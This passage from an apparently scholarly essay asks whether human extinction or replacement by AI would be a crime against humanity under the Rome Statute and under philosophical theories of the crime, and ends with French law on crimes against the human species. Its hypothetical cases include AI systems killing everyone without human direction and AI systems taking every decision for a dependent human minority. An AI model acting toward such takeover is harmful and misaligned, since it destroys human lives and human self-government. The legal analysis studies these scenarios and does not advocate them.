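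The policy requirement is harder to satisfy. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, a companion text that states adopted to guide the judges, the state or organisation must actively promote or encourage the attack. Failing to stop it does not normally count. Article 7 does not define "organisation", and the judges disagreed about its meaning in 2010, when the court authorised an investigation of election violence in Kenya. The majority thought that any group able to violate basic human values could qualify, while Judge Hans-Peter Kaul thought the organisation had to resemble a state. A large AI company would probably pass the majority's test but might fail Kaul's.

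The defendant must know that the attack is under way and that his act is part of it, or intend it to be part of it. He need not know every detail of the plan. A technician who added a sterilising agent to the water supply, believing it was a vaccine, would not be guilty.

Genocide protects a narrower set of victims than crimes against humanity, although it might seem closer to the destruction of humanity. Article 6 requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such", and humanity is none of these. Someone who set out to kill everyone would know that he was destroying every nation and every religion, and a prosecutor could argue that he intended each destruction. The words "as such" make that argument difficult, because he would be killing Belgians for being human, not for being Belgian. The listed acts of genocide include measures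 intended to prevent births within a group, so preventing births among one ethnic group can be genocide, but preventing them among all human beings probably is not.

### Who can be guilty, and of what

Under Article 25, the court can try only natural persons, meaning human beings, so it could not try a company, a state or an AI system. The Nuremberg judges had held that men, not abstract entities, commit international crimes. They were answering the argument that only Germany as a state could be responsible, and they wanted to make sure that somebody was held responsible. If AI systems acted against their makers' wishes, the same principle could mean that nobody was held responsible.

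Whether the makers would be guilty depends on Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which normally requires a defendant to have acted with intent and knowledge. A defendant intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A man who blows up an airliner for the insurance money intends the passengers' deaths in this sense, even if he doesn't want them to die. A reckless man knows only that the result may occur and goes ahead anyway, which does not meet this standard.

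The court excludes recklessness mainly because of the word "will". An early decision in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, had included defendants who foresaw a risk and accepted it. In 2009, judges in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba rejected that view, citing the wording and the fact that the states negotiating the Statute had considered a clause on recklessness and dropped it. Later judgments have required near certainty. The tribunals for Rwanda and Yugoslavia had been less strict, and the Case Matrix Network, which collects case law on international crimes, quotes decisions in which recklessness was enough for "other inhumane acts".

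Suppose the directors of a company think there is a one-in-ten chance that their new AI system will kill everyone, and they switch it on. If it kills everyone, they have not committed extermination under the Rome Statute, because they did not think the deaths would occur. The same would be true if they had put the chance at one in two. This is perhaps the most important limit on applying crimes against humanity to AI, and some lawyers have proposed new offences that would remove it.

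Article 30 allows exceptions, and a military commander can be guilty because he should have known what his forces were doing. But that rule concerns crimes that subordinates commit, and it is doubtful that an AI system can commit a crime.

Article 22 makes such gaps difficult for judges to fill. They must interpret definitions strictly, may not extend them by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. It would therefore not be enough to show that replacing humanity resembles a listed act, or is worse than all of them.

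### Humanity as the victim in the Erdemović case

The Yugoslavia tribunal made a statement in the Erdemović case that seems to go further than these rules. On 16 July 1995, Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped to shoot unarmed Muslim men from Srebrenica at a farm near Pilica. The victims arrived by bus, and military police led them in groups of ten to a field, where a firing squad shot them from behind. Erdemović pleaded guilty to murder as a crime against humanity. He told the court that when he refused to shoot, his commanders told him he could line up with the victims, and that he thought of his wife and nine-month-old son.

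On 29 November 1996, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced Drazen Erdemovic to ten years in prison. Its press release, *The International Criminal Tribunal Hands Down Its First Sentence* (1996), described this as the first sentence for a crime against humanity by an international court since Nuremberg and Tokyo. In the judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1996), the judges wrote that such crimes go beyond the individual, because "when the individual is assaulted, humanity comes under attack and is negated". They concluded that "the concept of humanity as victim" essentially characterises the offence.

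This may have no legal effect. The prosecution had to prove murders and an attack on civilians, not an injury to humanity. If it proved these, no defendant could have escaped conviction by showing that humanity was unharmed.

The idea does appear in the judges' discussion of duress. Military courts after the Second World War had accepted duress as a defence only if, among other things, what the defendant did was not out of proportion to the evil he avoided. The judges wrote that when a man commits a crime against humanity by killing to save his own life, his life and the victim's are "not fully equivalent", because he is also attacking humanity as a whole. But they rejected Erdemović's defence because he had not proved the facts it depended on, so their decision did not rest on this argument.

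The idea had more effect on the scale of the penalty. The judges refused to start from the usual sentence for murder, reasoning that murder is a distinct crime and does not involve an assault on humanity. They held that crimes against humanity call for the most severe penalties unless there are mitigating circumstances, which they found in this case.

According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, the appeal judges decided in October 1997 that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier on such a charge, and that Erdemović's guilty plea had not been informed. Nobody had made clear to him that the alternative charge, a war crime, was less serious. He then pleaded guilty to the war crime, and a new chamber gave him five years in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1998). The case that produced the famous sentence therefore ended without a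 conviction for a crime against humanity. In 2000 the tribunal's appeal judges held in another case that the law makes no distinction in seriousness between the two offences, which removed most of the reason for a special scale of penalties.

Philosophers have gone on discussing the sentence. Santilli (2011), in *Ontological Crimes Against Humanity*, takes it to mean that the victim is humankind as a collective being. The phrase "humanity as a whole" supports this reading, but "negated" fits better if "humanity" means humanness, since a massacre can deny that its victims are human but can hardly negate the billions of people elsewhere.

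### The planned convention

A new treaty could change the definition of crimes against humanity. Genocide has had its own convention since 1948, but crimes against humanity have no comparable treaty. The International Law Commission (2019) recommended one based on its own draft of fifteen articles. The draft takes its definition from the Rome Statute with three changes, according to the American Branch of the International Law Association's *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group*. One change removes the definition of gender. The association adds that the commission never considered the merits of adding further crimes.

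In December 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed to hold a conference on the crimes against humanity treaty in 2028 and 2029, and a preparatory committee met in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026. *Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group* (Smyth, 2026) lists the meetings and their topics but, by prior agreement, leaves out what the delegations said. In Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026), two lawyers who attended report that most states supported the project, although Russia contested the chair's election within five minutes of the opening.

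Delegations suggested adding new crimes, including gender apartheid, reproductive violence, forced marriage, the slave trade, environmental harm, starvation and colonial crimes. Human extinction and AI were not among the suggestions. Germany and Liechtenstein supported the treaty but seemed reluctant to add any crimes, perhaps because the treaty would lose votes if it covered more of them. Governments then had until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments, and the United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* page lists more than sixty submissions. The committee meets again in April 2027.

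The duty to prevent these crimes may be the part of the draft most relevant to extinction, since nobody would be left to hold a trial afterwards. States disagree about how strong this duty should be. Pezzano (2026), in *The Collective Dimension of the Obligation to Prevent Crimes Against Humanity*, reports that Nigeria wants to delete the general obligation and that Iran would leave cooperation to each state's discretion. Colombia and Brazil would add a standard of due diligence. The Nordic countries propose a committee that could urgently refer a situation to the General Assembly. Even the strongest version would cover only crimes against humanity as the treaty defines them, so it would not require states to prevent accidental or voluntary extinction.

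### The four replacement cases

| Case | Nearest listed act | Main obstacles to a conviction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killing | Extermination | The killer acts alone; AI systems act without human direction; people foresaw only a risk |
| Imposed childlessness | Enforced sterilisation | The same, or the infertility is temporary |
| Dependent minority | Enforced sterilisation of the majority; perhaps nothing for the survivors | Losing control is not a listed act |
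| Consensual replacement | None | There is no listed act, and therefore no attack |

If a government used AI systems to kill everyone, this would be extermination. The definition covers destroying a whole population, even though it mentions only conditions of life calculated to destroy "part of a population". The drafters wrote that extermination "includes" such conduct, and destroying a whole population also destroys its parts. The dead would include soldiers, but they are a small fraction of 8 billion people, and courts have held that a population is still civilian if it contains some soldiers.

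Article 7 is harder to apply to a lone killer. If a biologist made a pathogen in a private laboratory and murdered billions of people by releasing it, he would not have committed a crime against humanity on the ordinary reading of the article, because no state or organisation had a policy of committing the murders. The policy requirement helps keep unconnected crimes out of an international court, but it also excludes killings by one person who can do more damage than an army.

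If AI systems decided to kill everyone without human direction, the only possible defendants would be people who knowingly took part. To convict them, a prosecutor would still have to show that a group of AI systems was an "organisation" with a policy. The word might cover such a group, but Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires ambiguities to be resolved in the defendant's favour.

In practice, the court could try people only for failed attempts, because a successful one would leave no judges alive. Article 25 covers an attempt only once the defendant has taken a substantial step towards committing the crime, and research that might one day make the killing possible would not be enough.

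**Imposed childlessness.** The crime of enforced sterilisation fits an infection that leaves people sterile well. According to the *Elements of Crimes*, the perpetrator must have deprived one or more people of their biological reproductive capacity without medical justification or their genuine consent. The infection need not hurt anyone, and the victims need not have met the person who released it. On the literal reading that worries Neuman, billions of sterilisations under a government's policy would themselves be the attack that a crime against humanity requires.

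The *Elements* exclude birth control whose effect is not permanent in practice. If the infection wore off after twenty years, or if the government kept a cure in reserve, a defendant could argue that he had sterilised nobody. A prosecutor might answer that twenty years is permanent for a woman of thirty, or charge "other inhumane acts" and rely on the mental suffering.

A defendant who ended the species by sterilising people would be guilty of the same offence as one who sterilised a single province, and extinction would affect only the sentence. Extermination would not apply, because it requires killing. Article 7 therefore protects each person's ability to have children, and protects any interest humanity has in continuing only as a side effect.

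**Dependent minority.** The sterilised majority would have the same case as before. The survivors and their descendants are in a different position, because nobody has killed, sterilised or hurt them, and their complaint is that AI systems make every important decision. The most plausible charges are these:

- *Imprisonment or forcible transfer.* These would apply if the AI systems confined people to a reserve or moved them there by force. They would not apply if people could live where they liked.
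- *Enslavement.* This means exercising powers that go with owning a person. Deciding who may have children with whom, as zoos do with animals, might qualify. Running the economy and the courts on people's behalf would not.
- *Persecution.* Taking part in government is a human right, and losing it altogether might be a severe enough deprivation. But the perpetrator must target a group on political, racial, religious or similar grounds that international law universally recognises as impermissible, and being human is not among them. The deprivation must also be connected with another listed act or crime. The sterilisations might supply that connection at first, but less plausibly a century later.
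- *Apartheid.* An institutionalised regime of systematic oppression and domination is the closest description of what the survivors might face. The definition, however, concerns domination by one racial group over another, and AI systems are not a racial group.
- *Other inhumane acts.* These require great suffering or serious injury, and the survivors live in comfort.

Apartheid is the natural candidate for an analogy, but Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy. The states that want to add gender apartheid to the new convention evidently think the existing wording does not extend even from race to sex. The survivors would also have trouble finding a defendant, because the AI systems could not stand trial and the people who had handed power to them would be dead within a few generations.

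Consensual replacement would not be a crime against humanity under Article 7, even if a world government adopted a policy of ending births, because its officials would not have committed or encouraged any listed act. Choosing to have no children is not an offence, and sterilising someone with her genuine consent is not enforced sterilisation. There would also be no attack, because Article 7 defines an attack in terms of listed acts. Other elements of the crime could be present, since the officials would be natural persons who knew what they were doing and intended the result.

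Small changes to the case could alter this. Under the *Elements*, consent obtained by deception is not genuine, so officials who sterilised people after getting their agreement by lying could be guilty. Officials who sterilised the few who refused, or children too young to agree, could also be guilty. Propaganda that merely persuaded people not to have children would be much harder to prosecute, because it would not deprive anyone of the capacity to reproduce.

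If none of this happened, a prosecutor might cite the Erdemović judgment to argue that humanity was the victim. But the judges wrote that humanity comes under attack when someone assaults an individual, and consensual replacement involves no such assault.

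## Whom or what crimes against humanity injure: the main theories

The Rome Statute does not explain why a murder committed as part of an attack on civilians should count as a crime against humanity. Santilli asks what humanity could be, given that every murder is a crime but only some are crimes against humanity. Hogers writes in *Crimes against Humanity and Extreme Power Imbalances* that theorists generally look for the answer in the victims, the perpetrators or the acts of violence.

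Renzo (2012), in *Crimes Against Humanity and the Limits of International Criminal Law*, points out that a theorist must explain both what we mean by calling a crime one "against humanity" and why outsiders may punish it, since states normally have exclusive jurisdiction over crimes on their own territory. The first question matters more for replacement by AI, because a replacement that everyone agreed to could perhaps be a crime against humanity, but only if these crimes injure something besides individual people.

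### Arendt and the diversity of peoples

Arendt's answer, in the *Epilogue*, depends on separating three things the Nazis did to the Jews. In 1935 they passed laws that took away Jews' rights as citizens, which was a crime within Germany. From 1938 they drove Jews out of the country, which was also an offence against the states that had to deal with the uninvited refugees. Governments had done both before. Then the Nazis decided to make an entire people disappear from the earth, which Arendt thought was a new crime.

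Arendt argued that human beings exist as many different peoples, and that words like "mankind" would mean nothing without that diversity. Whoever sets out to destroy a people therefore attacks a feature of the human status, which everyone shares. The Nazis committed this crime on the body of the Jewish people. Arendt thought the long history of hatred of Jews explained why the Nazis chose those victims, but not the nature of the crime. She concluded that a Jewish court could rightly judge Eichmann for what he had done to Jews, but that the crime against humanity called for an international tribunal.

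One objection is that this makes the category too narrow. A dictator who tortures 50,000 political opponents is a standard example of someone guilty of crimes against humanity, yet he has not reduced the number of peoples in the world. A more serious objection is that the argument seems to misidentify the injury. The Nazis wronged the people they murdered, and it is a little chilling to add that they also reduced the variety of the human race, as if the victims had mattered for their rarity.

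Arendt has a partial answer to both. She thought the Jerusalem judges should have told Eichmann that he had carried out a policy of not sharing the earth with certain peoples, as though he and his superiors had any right to decide who should inhabit the world. This has little to do with the value of variety. On this reading, the offence is claiming the right to make that decision, and anyone who claims it threatens everybody, because he could apply it to any group. Arendt expected that someone would apply it to other groups. She worried that automation would make large parts of the population superfluous even as workers, and thought it conceivable that people in an automated economy would try to exterminate everyone below a certain level of intelligence. People grouped by intelligence are not a people in the ordinary sense, so she evidently did not mean to confine the crime to attacks on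 nations.

A crime of this sort, at least as Arendt described it, must wrong individuals, because the perpetrator attacks diversity by killing people. Her idea of diversity might also support claims she didn't make, a separate question that comes up again below.

### Luban and the political animal

Arendt refers to both humanness and humankind without saying how they are related. David Luban connects them in *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* (2004). He thinks a crime against humanity must both violate its victims' humanness and concern all humankind.

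| | Concerns all humankind | Concerns the local community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Violates the victims' humanness** | Crimes against humanity | A sadistic murder |
| **Violates nobody's humanness** | Large-scale environmental destruction | An ordinary theft |

A company that wrecks an ocean for profit does something that matters to everyone, but it does not treat any particular person as less than human. A sadist who tortures a stranger to death denies his victim's humanity about as thoroughly as anyone can. But the police and courts where he lives can deal with him, and people elsewhere have no special standing in the matter.

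To explain how a crime could satisfy both conditions, Luban starts from Aristotle's idea that human beings are political animals. We need organised groups to live decently, but our individual interests clash with the group's, a combination that Kant called "unsocial sociability". Any organisation strong enough to protect us could also destroy us, and we can't escape the danger by living alone. When a state or similar organisation turns its power on the people it should be protecting, it attacks their nature as political animals. Renzo summarises the idea, which the philosopher Richard Vernon reached independently, as "a perversion of politics". The crime concerns all humankind because everyone has to live under some such organisation and so has an interest in preventing such attacks.

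The theory explains features of the law that otherwise look arbitrary, such as the requirement that a state or organisation have a policy of attacking civilians. Renzo finds it largely convincing as an account of the law since Nuremberg, although he wants to change that law.

The main objection to Luban's theory is that it misdescribes what happens to the victims. The lawyer Robert Dubler cites the 1999 attack on Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, in which rebels abducted thousands of children to use as soldiers and sex slaves. He doesn't think that "an attack on our character as political animals" captures the essence of that atrocity. Luban could reply that he is trying to describe only what distinguished the attack from thousands of separate kidnappings. That seems right, but the more he relies on this reply, the less his theory connects the victims' humanness to the worst of what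 they suffered.

On Luban's theory, a crime against humanity must wrong an individual, because humanness belongs to individuals and a perpetrator can violate it only by doing something to one of them. Consensual replacement would therefore belong in the same category as environmental destruction. It would concern humankind more than anything else ever has, but it would not violate anyone's humanness.

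The dependent minority is a more interesting case for Luban, because the survivors' loss is political. Duff, in *Crimes Against Humanity and Hostes Generis Humani*, takes Luban to mean that these crimes attack the possibility of political life, and therefore of human life. If that is the injury, AI systems might inflict it while treating the survivors kindly. Unlike Luban's perpetrators, they would not persecute or kill anyone, but they would do the harm that makes persecution by a state so serious. Whether the survivors suffer this injury depends largely on how much political life human beings need. Duff notes that Luban claims both that people can live human lives only in political communities and that such communities need a state. Anarchists, Duff adds, deny the second claim. An anarchist might say that the survivors would still have a political life if they held meetings and settled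 their own quarrels. But if the machines could overrule every decision, the meetings might give them little of one.

### Whether harm to the victims is harm to humanity

Larry May, an American philosopher, approaches the subject from the defendant's side. In *Crimes Against Humanity: A Normative Account* (2005), he treats international trials as an intrusion that needs justification and offers two principles to justify it.

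Under the *security principle*, a state loses its right to exclude outsiders who step in to help if it attacks the physical security or subsistence of its own people, or cannot or will not protect them. The *international harm principle* gives outsiders a reason of their own to prosecute. May thinks a domestic court is entitled to punish crimes because they harm the domestic community, and an international court is entitled to do so when crimes harm the international community. He expects crimes to harm the international community when the perpetrators choose their victims for belonging to a group, or when a state or similar body is involved.

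May compares humanity to a club to explain how violence against one group could harm humanity. If a gang beats up a man for belonging to a club, the other members have a grievance too, because they have reason to be afraid and because the gang has treated him as a stand-in for any of them. Someone who kills people for their ethnicity likewise ignores who they are as individuals. May thinks we all have an interest in not being treated this way, since we all belong to groups we did not choose and cannot easily leave.

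The comparison is weakest on its most important point, the reason for the attack. The gang attacked the man for belonging to the club, but the men who murdered Tutsis in Rwanda attacked them for being Tutsis, not for belonging to humanity. If the comparison shows that anyone other than the dead has a grievance, it shows that other Tutsis do.

Some perpetrators do not care what group their victims belong to. Luban observes that rebels in Sierra Leone slaughtered civilians mainly because the civilians lived near the diamond mines, and that Congolese warlords did the same to reach deposits of coltan, an ore used in electronics. May could say that such violence harms humanity in another way, by spreading across borders. Renzo has argued elsewhere that this account gives the wrong results. He imagines a gang of diamond traffickers that tortures, rapes and enslaves the members of small tribes living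 beside a mine. On May's account, the gang harms humanity if the tribes have neighbours to whom the violence may spread, but the same acts against the same number of people are ordinary crimes if the tribes live somewhere remote.

Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, also American philosophers, object to the basic step in this argument. They accept that perpetrators may harm the humanity of their victims, but deny that this harms humanity, because "humanity" means humanness in the first phrase and humankind in the second. Similarly, someone who breaks a violinist's fingers has attacked her musicianship but hasn't injured all musicians. Altman's *The Persistent Fiction of Harm to Humanity* (2006) was part of a symposium on May's book. May's own contribution, *Humanity, International Crime, and the Rights of Defendants* (2006), refers readers to Altman and Wellman's article as a "good defense"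 against May's alternative.

I think this objection succeeds against May's account of genocide and persecution, where most of humankind survives unhurt. But the change of meaning doesn't weaken the argument in the case where everyone is killed, because someone who attacks the humanness of every living person has also harmed all humankind. The idea of harm to humankind adds little in that case, though, since each of the 8 billion victims already has a complaint.

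Altman and Wellman justify international courts without appealing to harm to humanity. As Renzo describes their position, everyone has a duty to prevent and punish human rights abuses. An international court therefore has a reason to act whenever a state fails to, although there are good grounds for limiting it to widespread or systematic abuses. They base this on an impersonal demand of justice that the guilty not escape punishment. The demand is impersonal in that any fair court may do the punishing, but there must still be a victim whose rights the perpetrator has violated.

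The political theorist Norman Geras criticized May's argument on different grounds. According to Dissent's *Editor's page*, his review of the book identified a tension between the two principles, one of which undermines the other. One possible reason is that if a state that fails to protect its people has already lost its right to keep outsiders away, and the people need help, it is unclear why a court should also have to show that humanity was harmed.

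May's theory, too, requires a wronged individual. He holds that the harm to the international community follows from what perpetrators do to members of a group, and in consensual replacement nobody does anything to them.

### Macleod and the damage to humankind

The philosopher Christopher Macleod is more willing to treat humankind as a victim. In *Towards a Philosophical Account of Crimes Against Humanity* (2010), he sorts the definitions in the legal literature into two camps by how they interpret "humanity". (Renzo counts seven definitions in the article and thinks each can be traced back to either humanness or humankind.) Macleod thinks an adequate theory must show that crimes against humanity differ from lesser crimes in kind, not just in degree, and that only theories in one of the camps can do so. This is hard to show if the injury is to individual victims, because an ordinary murderer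 kills his victim just as completely as a war criminal does.

Macleod (2012), in *An Alternative Approach to the Harm of Genocide*, applies a similar idea to genocide. Most people believe that genocide is morally worse than mass murder on the same scale. Suppose one army kills 100,000 people to take their land and another kills 100,000 people to destroy their ethnic group. To explain why the second massacre would be worse, some writers argue that genocide does extra damage to individuals, and others that it damages the group. Macleod proposes that it damages humankind.

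This has an advantage over May's argument, because Macleod does not have to show that people on the other side of the world are less safe or worse off. But it makes the damage harder to identify. If humankind is just all human beings, damage to it should show up as damage to some of them, and the victims are again individuals and groups. If humankind is something more, Macleod needs to explain what it is and how it can be worse off. He also relies on the belief that genocide is worse than other mass murder, which someone could reject, or could explain without an additional victim. Genocide might be worse because of its motive, for example, just as a man who sets fire to a house because he hates the family inside may be more wicked than one who does it for the insurance money, even if both do the same damage.

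Even so, a crime that wrongs no individual is easiest to imagine under Macleod's theory. If humankind can suffer damage distinct from damage to individuals or groups, there is no obvious reason why that damage must always involve a wrong to individuals.

### The status of a single person

Renzo takes the opposite view from Macleod and thinks the whole injury is to one person. He thinks there is a tension in current law. The point of human rights is that people have them as individuals, whatever groups they belong to and however badly their states behave. But a torture victim can appeal to the law on crimes against humanity only if her torturer was taking part in an attack on many people. Renzo resolves the tension by dropping the requirement of an attack.

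His argument runs as follows:

1. People have human rights simply because they are human, and these rights protect the dignity that goes with that status.
2. Someone who violates a person's basic human rights treats her as if she lacked protections that every human being has.
3. He thereby denies her status as a human being, which is what makes his act a crime against humanity.
4. His duty not to do this is one he has as a fellow human being, not as a fellow citizen, so he must answer for it to all human beings.

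The fourth step explains why outsiders may punish the crime. It builds on Duff's view that people are always responsible to somebody, in virtue of some role. A teacher who misses a departmental deadline must answer to her colleagues, and if she neglects her sick parents she must answer to her family. Renzo thinks theft depends on a system of property that a political community has set up, so a thief answers to that community. He thinks rape and torture would be wrong even without a state, so those who commit them answer to humanity.

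None of the four steps mentions a group, a policy or a plan. Renzo therefore accepts that a rape in London on a Saturday night, unconnected to any wider attack, is a crime against humanity.

Renzo counts only violations of basic rights, meaning rights to the conditions for a minimally decent life. An employer who denies workers paid holidays therefore doesn't commit a crime against humanity, even though human rights documents include a right to them. Renzo also argues that international judges wouldn't have to try every murderer, because national courts are usually better at investigating, states' sovereignty deserves respect, and a single act can make someone answerable to more than one community. A lecturer who doesn't prepare her classes, for example, is answerable to her students, their parents, the faculty and the taxpayers. May asked whether Renzo had simply made humanity the group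 under attack. Renzo denies it, because an ordinary murderer is not taking part in any attack on humanity.

The strongest objection to Renzo is that he makes the category so wide that it no longer marks out anything special. He deliberately offers an account that fails Macleod's test. He allows that atrocities with a political organisation behind them may be worse than isolated crimes, but uses an argument from the legal scholar Mark Drumbl to show that this is not obvious. An ordinary murderer usually acts against the norms of his society, while a minor participant in a massacre often conforms to them, so the ordinary murderer may be more to blame. Renzo also concedes that there may be practical reasons to use a different name for isolated crimes, since states took a long time to agree on the present definition. But he insists that these crimes would still be "against humanness" whatever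 we called them. The disagreement is then partly about words, though people can still disagree about whether outsiders have a right to punish such crimes.

Applied to replacement by AI, Renzo's theory would close one of the gaps in the Rome Statute, because a lone killer who used a pathogen to kill billions of people would be guilty of a crime against humanity for each victim. It would also give the survivors in the dependent minority an argument, though not a conclusive one. They have food, safety and comfort, so their lives might count as more than minimally decent. But Renzo cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who describes basic rights as those we need in order to enjoy any others, and people who have no say over their rulers keep their other rights only as long as the rulers allow it.

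Renzo's theory also gives defenders of replacement a possible argument. He distinguishes violating a right, which is unjustified, from infringing one, which is acting against it with a moral justification. On his account, someone who only infringes a person's rights does not deny her humanity, so sterilising everyone for the sake of happier artificial successors would not be a crime against humanity if it were morally justified. Shiller rules out force. Very few people would accept such a justification, but anyone who committed the crime would probably believe it, and a court that used Renzo's definition would have to consider the argument.

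Atadjanov also thinks that crimes against humanity injure humanness, but he keeps the legal definition, including the requirement of an attack. By humanness he means a combination of qualities that includes dignity, freedom, reason, and a civilised and humane attitude to other people. A guard who holds someone prisoner unlawfully but treats him well still injures humanness, because he denies the prisoner's freedom. This is useful here because AI systems might also treat people well while denying their freedom.

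Atadjanov's concept of humanness is weak because it combines elements that seem to belong to different people. Dignity and freedom belong to the victim, but when a killer fails to be civilised or humane, the failing seems to be his own. Atadjanov partly admits this, and says that crimes against humanity attack some elements of humanness in practice and undermine others in a more theoretical sense. Roxin warned against protected goods that are too abstract to grasp, and a good that includes both the victim's freedom and the offender's civility comes close to being too abstract.

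Including reason creates another difficulty, which Atadjanov had no cause to consider. He says that animals lack humanness because they cannot reason. If AI systems could reason, and were free and had dignity, an advocate of replacement could claim that humanness would survive human extinction. Atadjanov could answer that he wants to protect the humanness of people, as the word suggests, but he would then be relying on species membership, not on the qualities he lists.

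Under both theories, a crime against humanity must wrong some individual. Renzo holds that the crime consists in violating somebody's rights. Atadjanov holds that humanness is a quality people have, and that the crime requires someone to attack it in them. If the last generation chose to have no children, its members' humanness would end when they died, as everybody's does, and nobody would have violated it.

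### Humanity as the community that calls offenders to account

Humanity might also figure in the crime as the community to which the offender must answer. Luban takes this view in a 2018 article on the *hostis generis humani* (enemy of all humanity), a label lawyers once applied to pirates. He thinks that a tyrant on trial is still a member of the human community, and that making him answer to it helps bring that community into existence.

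Duff admires this but doubts that it can justify an international court, because he thinks criminal law belongs to political communities. A domestic court tries only those moral wrongs that violate the civil order, meaning the terms on which citizens live together, and it speaks for the citizens. Humanity is at most a moral community. It has no common government or civil order, so it is not clear whose law an international court would be enforcing in humanity's name.

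The International Criminal Court acts only when national courts can't or won't, and this rule can be read in two ways. On one reading, offenders answer to humanity, and national courts try them on its behalf because that is more efficient. On the other, offenders ought to answer to their fellow citizens, and an international trial is the next best thing. Duff prefers the second reading and compares the court to a children's home, which may look after a child well when her parents have failed her but cannot give her parental care. Similarly, judges in The Hague can punish a tyrant, but they cannot make him answer to the people whose citizenship he denied.

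Duff suggests replacing the community of humanity with a community of nations. States share some understanding of how a state should treat its citizens, and they have an interest in whether the others live up to it. When one of them fails, the court may act for the rest, on behalf of the citizens whom their own state has abandoned. Duff is by no means confident that this works and says it needs a lot more development.

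One objection is that a community of nations may be no more real than a community of humanity, and Duff acknowledges that the community of nations is more an aspiration than a fact. Renzo also objects, asking why, if we answer to our colleagues for our duties as colleagues, we do not answer to our fellow human beings for our duties as human beings. Duff would presumably reply that we do, morally, but that a moral community has no criminal courts.

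Only this approach leaves open who or what the crime injures, so it does not exclude a crime with no wronged individual. A state may punish conduct that undermines its civil order even when there is no particular victim, as it does with bribery. A country might, for example, regard itself as a partnership between generations and think that citizens who planned to end it were betraying its basic values. But if everyone agreed to the plan, including the judges and the police, it is difficult to see which community they would be betraying. No other people would be left to hold the last generation to account. AI systems might hold a trial afterwards, but they would be the plan's beneficiaries and probably not members of the community that had ended.

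### Stretching the theories to consensual replacement

Of these accounts, Arendt's and Macleod's are the most likely to support treating consensual replacement as a crime against humanity, because in both, the crime also injures something beyond the individual victims.

Arendt's argument would imply that if destroying one people is an attack on human diversity, ending all of them must be a greater one. It would end the thousands of languages, religions and ways of life whose variety gives the word "mankind" its meaning. Arendt also wrote in *The Human Condition* (1958) that each birth brings into the world someone who can begin something new. A generation that decided to have no children would end such beginnings.

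I don't think this argument works, because human diversity can decline without anyone attacking it. The Shakers, an American Protestant sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful, largely because they believe in celibacy and do not have children. When the last Shaker dies, the world will have lost a distinctive community, but nobody will have committed a crime against it. This differs from genocide because the Shakers chose their way of life and nobody decided for them that they should disappear. Arendt condemned Eichmann for making that decision for others. In consensual replacement, all of humanity would be in the Shakers' position.

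Eichmann decided who may inhabit the earth by excluding people already living on it. The last generation could be said to do the same to everyone who might have come after them, but only if people who might exist have a claim to do so. This is the disputed premise discussed in connection with Beard and Kaczmarek. If Arendt's theory were extended this way, it would depend on that premise, and someone who accepted the premise could condemn the replacement without mentioning diversity.

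The argument from Macleod is more direct. If the loss of one people damages humankind, the loss of all of them would seem to damage it as much as anything could, and the damage does not depend on whether anybody consented. The Shakers are less of a problem for this argument. Macleod could say that their disappearance will damage humankind slightly but isn't a crime because no one is causing it on purpose, whereas officials who organised the end of the human race would be acting on purpose.

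Ordinary law sometimes punishes people for damaging what is theirs. In many countries, the owner of a historic house commits an offence if he demolishes it without permission, even if he hurts nobody. Perhaps the last generation would be like that owner, and humankind like the house.

But the law protects historic houses for other people, including those not yet born. If every living person wanted the house gone and no one else would ever be born, it would be hard to say for whose sake the law should save it. Saving it for its own sake would appeal to impersonal value, which most theorists of crimes against humanity have tried to do without. The idea that extinction damages humankind is also odd, because humankind survives the destruction of a people and is poorer for it, but does not survive extinction. We do think that death harms the person who dies, even though he no longer exists afterwards,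 because he had a life of his own to lose. To say the same of humankind when none of its members has a complaint, Macleod would have to show that it has interests separate from theirs.

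## Crimes against the human species in French law and in treaty proposals

Theorists who treat humankind as a victim find it hard to say what it could lose apart from what its members lose. The French Parliament did not try to answer this when it created "crimes against the human species" in 2004 and put them in the penal code next to crimes against humanity. The category covers two acts, organised eugenics and reproductive cloning, and has no offence of ending the species. A person could commit either act without anyone dying.

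### What France made criminal

France created the category of crimes against the human species in a general law on medical ethics, the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004 relative à la bioéthique* (2004). One offence is carrying out a eugenic practice that tends to organise the selection of persons. The other, as worded in French Business Law's *Article L2163-1 of the French Public Health Code*, is an intervention intended to bring about the birth of a child genetically identical to another person, living or dead. Each carries thirty years in prison and a fine of 7.5 million euros.

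The cloning offence depends on the aim of the intervention, so a child does not have to be born. A doctor who places a cloned embryo in a woman's womb has committed the crime even if the pregnancy ends in miscarriage a week later. A single intervention is enough, even if everyone involved agreed to it.

The eugenics offence depends on the word "organise". A couple at a fertility clinic who pick one embryo over another are selecting, but they are hardly organising the selection of persons. The line is less clear when a health service pays for a test and recommends it to everyone. The national ethics committee (CCNE) noticed this difficulty in *Avis 138*, which describes how talk of eugenics returned to the press and public debate while Parliament was revising the bioethics law. One cause was a proposal to screen embryos for abnormal numbers of chromosomes.

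The law also covers people other than the main offender. In August 2004 Fenech, in *Question écrite n° 46147*, asked the justice minister how he would use the new law against sects whose doctrines involved eugenics or cloning. The minister replied that it could apply to the scientists, the suppliers of biological material, and a French sect leader living abroad, even where cloning was legal. Advertising eugenics or cloning is also an offence. So is giving one's own cells or gametes for cloning, which the minister said was commonly called "client cloning" and which carries ten years in prison.

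Article 214-4 goes further, setting a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for taking part in a group that has begun to prepare either crime. Oddly, this means that three people who rent a laboratory and order cloning equipment risk a longer sentence than one person who clones a child alone.

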